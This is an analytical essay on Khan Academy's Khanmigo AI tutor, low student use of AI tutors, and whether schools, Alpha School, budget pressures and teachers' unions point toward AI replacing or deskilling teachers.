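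Results from a different product suggest that teachers can increase students' use of an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored higher at the end of the year than similar students who used Goblins less. They may have been more motivated, however, and only 6 percent of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week. Solving problems in Goblins is also not the same as asking the AI questions. If Goblins worked better because teachers assigned the problems, the benefit depended on extra work by teachers.

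### What low use means for teachers

Meyer and Justin Reich, a historian of education technology, saw Khan's remark about "human systems" as a large concession. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer called investing in people more promising and said Reich and others had recommended it for decades. He doubted that Khan's backers in the technology industry would be as excited about it, or that Khan was the right person to lead it. In a LinkedIn post that Meyer quotes, Reich asked what case remained for venture-funded education companies, since improving human systems is small, local work that does not scale.

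Khan Academy has no investors to satisfy, but Reich's point about scale also applies to it. Khan promised an AI tutor for every student because human tutors for all of them would cost too much. If most students need an adult to get them to use the AI, schools still have to pay for much of the human attention that made tutoring too expensive.

Khan had less to concede about teachers, because he had already estimated that at most 10 percent of students would get far alone with tools like his, and he had given teachers the job of motivating the rest. The Tennessee results largely fit that estimate. With scheduled practice time and an adult in charge, students averaged half an hour a week on Khan Academy's exercises, far more than students usually do when use is voluntary. No group had the scheduled time without the adult, so the schedule may partly explain the higher use. But the trial gives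 no reason to think that students would have worked alone with the chatbot.

A full-time maths tutor who commented on Meyer's post described what a chatbot leaves out. The tutor estimated that 40 percent of the job is remembering to ask about things like a student's friends or language test, another 40 percent is building confidence, and only 20 percent is teaching maths. These are one person's guesses, but they fit Khan's view that the relationship makes students willing to work. Craig Barton, who interviewed Meyer for Eedi, offered a counterexample. Some students in a study by his company had said they were more willing to ask an AI questions than to ask their teacher, because it was less embarrassing. An AI tutor might answer questions that those students would never have asked a teacher.

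Low use therefore supports Khan's claim that students need teachers, but it weakens his claim that an AI tutor will give teachers more time for them. A teacher who has to get students started, keep them working and persuade them to take Khanmigo's help has more to do. Two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor show how hard this can be. Schools set aside two half-hour sessions a week, but children used the tutor for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to Stanford SCALE's *Study*. Oreopoulos and Low note that when human tutors encouraged the children, use went up but achievement did not. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that the children never used the software enough to show whether AI tutoring works (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

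AI can also help during a lesson without students having to talk to it. Meyer led the development of an Amplify feature in which students type answers to an open-ended problem and the AI picks four for the class to discuss, three that work and one that doesn't. The teacher then asks which one is different and why. No teacher could read 35 answers mid-lesson and pick the four most useful, so the software allows a discussion that might not otherwise happen. Meyer has a stake in the product and gave Eedi no measurements of its effect. He argues that the feature suits students better than a chatbot because they care what their classmates and teacher think of their work. It doesn't give the teacher any free time, since the teacher spends the lesson talking with students.

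## Whether schools could use AI to replace teachers anyway

When Khan says that AI won't replace teachers, he is making a claim about both whether AI can do a teacher's job and whether the people who pay for schools will use it to employ fewer or lower-paid adults. Students in Tennessee made little use of the AI tutor even with an adult in the room, which suggests that AI can't do all of a teacher's job. But the people who pay for schools could still use it to employ fewer or lower-paid adults even if it did the job badly, just as they already accept large classes and long spells with a substitute when money or staff run short.

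### Khan's reasons

Khan set out most of his case in *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?*, an August 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast interview with Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean. He wants his own children to have a caring adult who notices when they do well, or asks how they would feel if someone spoke to them the way they had just spoken to a classmate. Few parents would disagree, but this shows only that a class needs an adult. A sports coach or a teaching assistant can have that conversation as well as a qualified maths teacher can.

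Zingales had raised this point with his comparison to Uber, in which an adult still supervises but software takes over the skilled work. He called this "Uberization", and added that a self-driving car would soon replace the driver too. In explaining his optimism, Khan mainly addressed the driverless car. He said he could see five driverless taxis at any intersection in his town, but classrooms would not go the same way because children need a caring adult. This is a good reason to expect an adult in every classroom, but it leaves largely open how qualified that adult would be. Four months later, in a New York Times op-ed that also appeared as DT Next's *Labour displacement*, Khan wrote that Uber and Lyft "shrank the taxi industry" in less than a decade.

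Khan also compares AI to textbooks. He said on the podcast that teachers feared for their jobs when the first textbooks came out 150 years ago, and now can't imagine teaching without one. In ParentMap's *How to Help Your Child Thrive in an AI-Driven World*, he dated the same fear to the early 1900s. He gave no source in either interview. Even if he is right about the fear, the comparison proves little. School enrolment grew enormously in the twentieth century, so schools would have needed more teachers with or without textbooks. Textbooks also can't mark essays or answer questions, so teachers still had to do most of their work themselves. But a textbook can help someone who barely knows a subject teach it, and Zingales worries about AI for the same reason.

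Khan's most practical reason is that no school district he has talked to, anywhere in the world, has even hinted at using AI to replace teachers or to justify hiring less skilled ones. An administrator with such a plan would have little reason to tell Khan, who has promised to oppose it. But American districts' recent behaviour supports him. Morton (2026), in *Fewer students, more teachers*, reports that one in four public schools has lost at least 15 percent of its students since 2019, while the number of teachers has grown. Districts looking for an excuse to employ fewer teachers would have had a better one in falling enrolment than in AI.

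Khan has promised to argue against any district that replaces teachers with AI. He may be sincere, but he has no say in how districts staff their schools. McLean began the episode as a sceptic but ended it expecting Khan to stand in the way of harmful uses. Zingales said he trusted Khan completely but worried that others would bypass him, or that Khan Academy would change once he was gone. Zingales was thinking mostly of the data Khan Academy collects on how students learn, but the worry also applies to staffing, because a rival company can sell schools an AI tutor without sharing Khan's views on teachers.

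Khan's long-standing critics are less trusting. Watters writes that he predicted a revolution in "personalized learning" before he predicted one from AI, and she sees in both predictions "a real distaste for teachers" and for classrooms of students working together. Khan's comments on the podcast count against this account of his attitude. He defended public schools for spreading literacy and said that students who learn at their own pace should still tutor each other when they are in the same room.

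Watters has a stronger argument about dependence. Schools adopted learning management systems, the software that handles assignments and grades, although many people hated them, and now an outage can stop students from studying. Regardless of Khan's view of teachers, a school that came to rely on AI instead of a specialist could find it just as hard to go back.

Peter Greene instead objects in Curmudgucation that education technology companies ignore their past failures, build what they want to build and then expect users to adapt. He doesn't accuse Khan of undervaluing teachers, and he notes that this time nobody blamed teachers for Khanmigo's poor results. He also cites the Indiana teacher's remark that administrators were keener on Khanmigo than teachers were. This difference matters for jobs because administrators do the hiring.

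### Classes that have no specialist

McLean feared that budget cuts would leave rich children with human teachers helped by AI, and poor children with only AI or an assistant using it. Khan replied that he didn't share that fear but had others about AI in education, and began talking about cheating. He had given a better answer earlier in the interview, when he said AI could "raise the floor" for students who have only a substitute or the sports coach to teach them.

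In such a class, AI replaces part of a teacher's job, as Zingales feared. Students gain if they would otherwise have had the same coach without the software, but they may well lose if the school would have kept looking for a specialist.

The software can also affect how hard the school looks for a teacher. If a vacancy leads to failing grades and angry parents, the principal has to act. If AI makes the results tolerable, the principal can put off hiring, and the school saves the difference between a specialist's salary and a substitute's. This can happen without anyone deciding to replace a teacher. A district could guard against it by continuing to advertise the post and limiting how long a substitute may cover it, but Khan mentioned no such condition.

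AI may also improve the worst schooling less than Khan hopes. He thinks most students need an adult to hold them accountable, which is hard for a substitute who arrived last week. The classes that most need the software could therefore benefit least from it.

### Predictions of replacement and Alpha School

Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, expects the outcome that Zingales fears. *Duolingo CEO says AI is a better teacher than humans* (Ivanova, 2025) reports his view that computers will do most teaching within a few decades, because "it's just a lot more scalable to teach with AI than with teachers". He thinks schools will remain because families need childcare, and teachers will remain to take care of the students. Khan starts from the same problem, that one teacher can't give individual attention to 30 students, but he wants software to free teachers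 to teach better. Von Ahn sells a product that teaches without teachers, so he has as much reason to predict this outcome as Khan has to deny it. Von Ahn also expects the change to be slow and thinks quizzes and drills work badly for some subjects, such as history.

Bill Gates, whose foundation was one of Khan Academy's first large donors, is a less clear example. The headline of NBC DFW's *Bill Gates* was that AI would replace many doctors and teachers within ten years. In the February 2025 television interview it was based on, Gates said that great teachers were rare and that "great tutoring" would become free and commonplace over the next decade. Khan has promised much the same. Cheap tutoring could lead schools to employ fewer teachers, but the article doesn't quote Gates as saying it will.

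Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has already built its model around AI lessons. Students learn core subjects from software for about two hours a day and spend the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the adults, whom Alpha calls guides, motivate students but don't plan lessons or grade homework. By late 2026, Alpha had about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses.

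Alpha shows that a school can separate caring for students from teaching them subjects, at least for families who choose it. It has not yet shown that this is cheap. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that Alpha hires guides instead of licensed teachers but pays them at least $100,000 a year, and charges $45,000 to $75,000 in tuition. A school district could copy the software but pay its guides less.

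Alpha's results are hard to judge. Only 42 percent of its students met its goal of learning twice as fast as other students in both maths and reading, according to internal data that Arshad cites from The New York Times. The goal is demanding, so a student who misses it may still be doing well. Among students who started in the lower half nationally in maths, 37 percent met the maths goal by winter. Alpha has published strong test scores, but Scientific American points out that these may reflect the kind of student who attends. Former employees said the AI had produced faulty lesson plans. In an ordinary school, the teacher who plans the lesson has a chance to catch such mistakes.

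Alpha has tried hard to get public money. The Texas Tribune (2026), in an investigation with ProPublica, found that by spring 2026 it had applied to open charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, in at least ten states. Only Arizona had agreed. In all six states the reporters checked, officials had worried about what would become of teachers. One official in Utah feared that the adults would act more like "a life coach". Texas turned Alpha down in 2025, although its board of education had approved most charter applications over the previous decade.

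These refusals support Khan's belief that public authorities don't want to replace teachers. However, Texas then began paying for some students to attend private schools, and most of Alpha's 30-plus Texas campuses were admitted to the programme. The office in charge checked that a school operated in Texas, was accredited, had been running for two years and gave a standardised test each year. It did not check who would teach or how. Taxpayers can therefore fund schools without traditional teachers, even though the education board rejected the same model. This can happen without any district dismissing a teacher.

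Test scores from charter schools using Alpha's platform have been poor so far. At an Austin charter school that was already facing closure when it adopted the platform, the share of students in the lowest passing category rose from 19 to 21 percent, while the share at grade level fell from 10 percent to zero, according to The Texas Tribune. According to Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Unbound Academy, a new charter school in Arizona, promised in its application to give public students what was "previously only available at high price point private schools". Alpha's leaders predicted that after a year 65 percent of students would be proficient in English and 60 percent in maths, but preliminary state scores put the figures at 28 and 10 percent. The forecasts were far too high, but without a comparison group, the scores don't show that students would have learned more from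 ordinary teachers.

This evidence only partly supports McLean's fear. She expected the rich to keep human teachers, but some of them are paying a great deal for schools without teachers. Their children still get well-paid guides, though, and the parents can move them if the experiment fails. According to Arshad, over 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina also use Alpha's software, but without the prizes that Alpha offers to motivate students at its private campuses.

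### Budget cuts so far

Lucky doesn't expect teachers to lose their jobs to AI soon, but he expects the danger to come in the next harsh recession, when state legislators have to close a large deficit. Laying off half of a state's teachers and expecting AI to do their work would then look "more like a free lunch than unthinkable madness". Half is surely an exaggeration, since someone would still have to supervise the students. Legislators are more likely to enlarge classes or hire lower-paid adults, and they could defend either by pointing to the software. Lucky adds that Khanmigo's quality would make no difference, because Khan doesn't control state budgets.

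By early December 2026, no documented case had emerged of a public school district cutting teaching posts because AI had taken over the work. Districts have made cuts for other reasons. Amin (2026) reports in *Facing a midyear budget gap, Chicago Public Schools sends layoff notices* that the district told 283 employees they would lose their jobs after it budgeted for $150 million from the state that was never guaranteed. LA School Report's *Thousands of LAUSD Workers Face Layoffs That Didn’t Have to Happen* reports that a state fiscal watchdog called the Los Angeles school district significantly overstaffed and said a $3.6 billion deficit had made thousands of layoffs unavoidable.

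Los Angeles is a particularly poor fit for Lucky's prediction. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that the district barred all its students from using AI tools that same year while it reviewed its policies, so it is very unlikely to have been counting on AI tutors to cover for missing teachers. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that other districts faced growing public concern about AI over the same summer. For now, a politician's proposal to replace teachers with software would probably not be popular.

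However, the lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Layoffs make the news, but a district can also leave a post empty when someone retires, or let a substitute stay on because the software seems to work well enough. Neither would appear in a report about AI and job losses. Los Angeles and Chicago also show that districts short of money will cut staff even without AI. The greater risk may come after such cuts, if a school that has managed with software for two years no longer sees a reason to refill the posts.

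### What teachers' unions have done

Teachers' unions take the threat more seriously than Khan does. When Alpha applied to open an online charter school in Pennsylvania in January 2025, Arthur Steinberg of the American Federation of Teachers' state branch said his union would not accept districts "using AI to supplant the critical role of teachers". Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous parent's account of Alpha, quotes the remark.

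The national federation, known as the AFT, nevertheless works with AI companies. It runs a training academy for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, the AFT (2026) announced legally enforceable standards for AI in schools, negotiated with Microsoft, and in November it signed a similar agreement with Anthropic. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) lists three principles in the Anthropic agreement: schools control student data, educators stay in charge of teaching and other important decisions, and the company explains in plain language how its products work and where they fall short. In May, the AFT also called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, which would rule out Khanmigo's tutor there but not its tools for teachers.

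The 117,000-member Massachusetts Teachers Association is more hostile to AI. Its campaign toolkit, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), calls for keeping AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks. The toolkit lists job security among the things the union is fighting for and gives local branches sample contract language. The union agrees with Khan that teaching is a human connection no automated system can replace, but concludes that schools need money for educators rather than another tool.

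Job protections have gone furthest in higher education, where AFT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the promise of fully autonomous services as "a generational threat to campus labor". A toolkit from the AFT (2026) collects the contract terms that its branches have won, along with relevant state laws. Set beside the Anthropic agreement, they show how much depends on the wording:

| Protection | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
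| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms at Eastern Illinois University | Layoffs or reduced appointments as "a direct result" of generative AI | Cuts that the university blames on its budget; vacancies it never fills |
| Illinois law on college courses | AI as the only source of instruction; teachers without the required qualifications | Fewer teachers with larger classes |
| AFT agreement with Anthropic | AI taking teaching decisions out of educators' hands | How many educators a school employs, and at what pay |

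The Illinois law comes closest to answering Zingales because it requires a teacher and sets that teacher's qualifications. A similar rule for schools would prevent them from permanently using Khan's coach with a chatbot. It would also make it harder to use one in an emergency, unless it allowed temporary exceptions. The contract terms at Eastern Illinois would not stop Lucky's legislators, who could truthfully say they were cutting posts because the money had run out.

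### Why teaching would be different

Khan is much more pessimistic about other occupations. In his op-ed, he wrote that AI would displace workers "at a scale many people don't yet realize", and gave the example of a call centre in the Philippines whose new AI agents could replace 80 percent of the staff. He expects large job losses in driving, warehouse work and software engineering. *The godfather of AI predicts mass unemployment is on its way* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if white-collar work shrank by even 10 percent, "it's going to feel like a depression".

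Khan lists teaching among the fields where jobs will be available, citing a UNESCO estimate that the world will be short of 44 million teachers by 2030. A shortage protects people who already teach, but it also gives schools that can't find the teachers they want a reason to try pairing software with less qualified adults.

Khan's other reason is that teaching depends on human contact. That alone may not protect teachers' jobs, since call centre workers also spent their days talking to people. Callers may have preferred a person, but the company paying for the service decided. Students don't choose how their schools are staffed either, but their parents vote and complain, and young children need an adult in the room whatever the software can do. These are better reasons to expect teaching to survive than the limits of chatbots, though they are stronger reasons to keep an adult in the classroom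 than to employ a qualified teacher.

If Khan is right about other jobs, Lucky's recession is more likely. Mass white-collar unemployment would cut the tax revenue that pays for schools while many educated people were looking for work. Some could retrain as teachers, and Khan wants companies that profit from automation to put 1 percent of their profits towards retraining. Others might take lower-paid jobs supervising students while software taught them, and a district short of money could hire these supervisors straight away.
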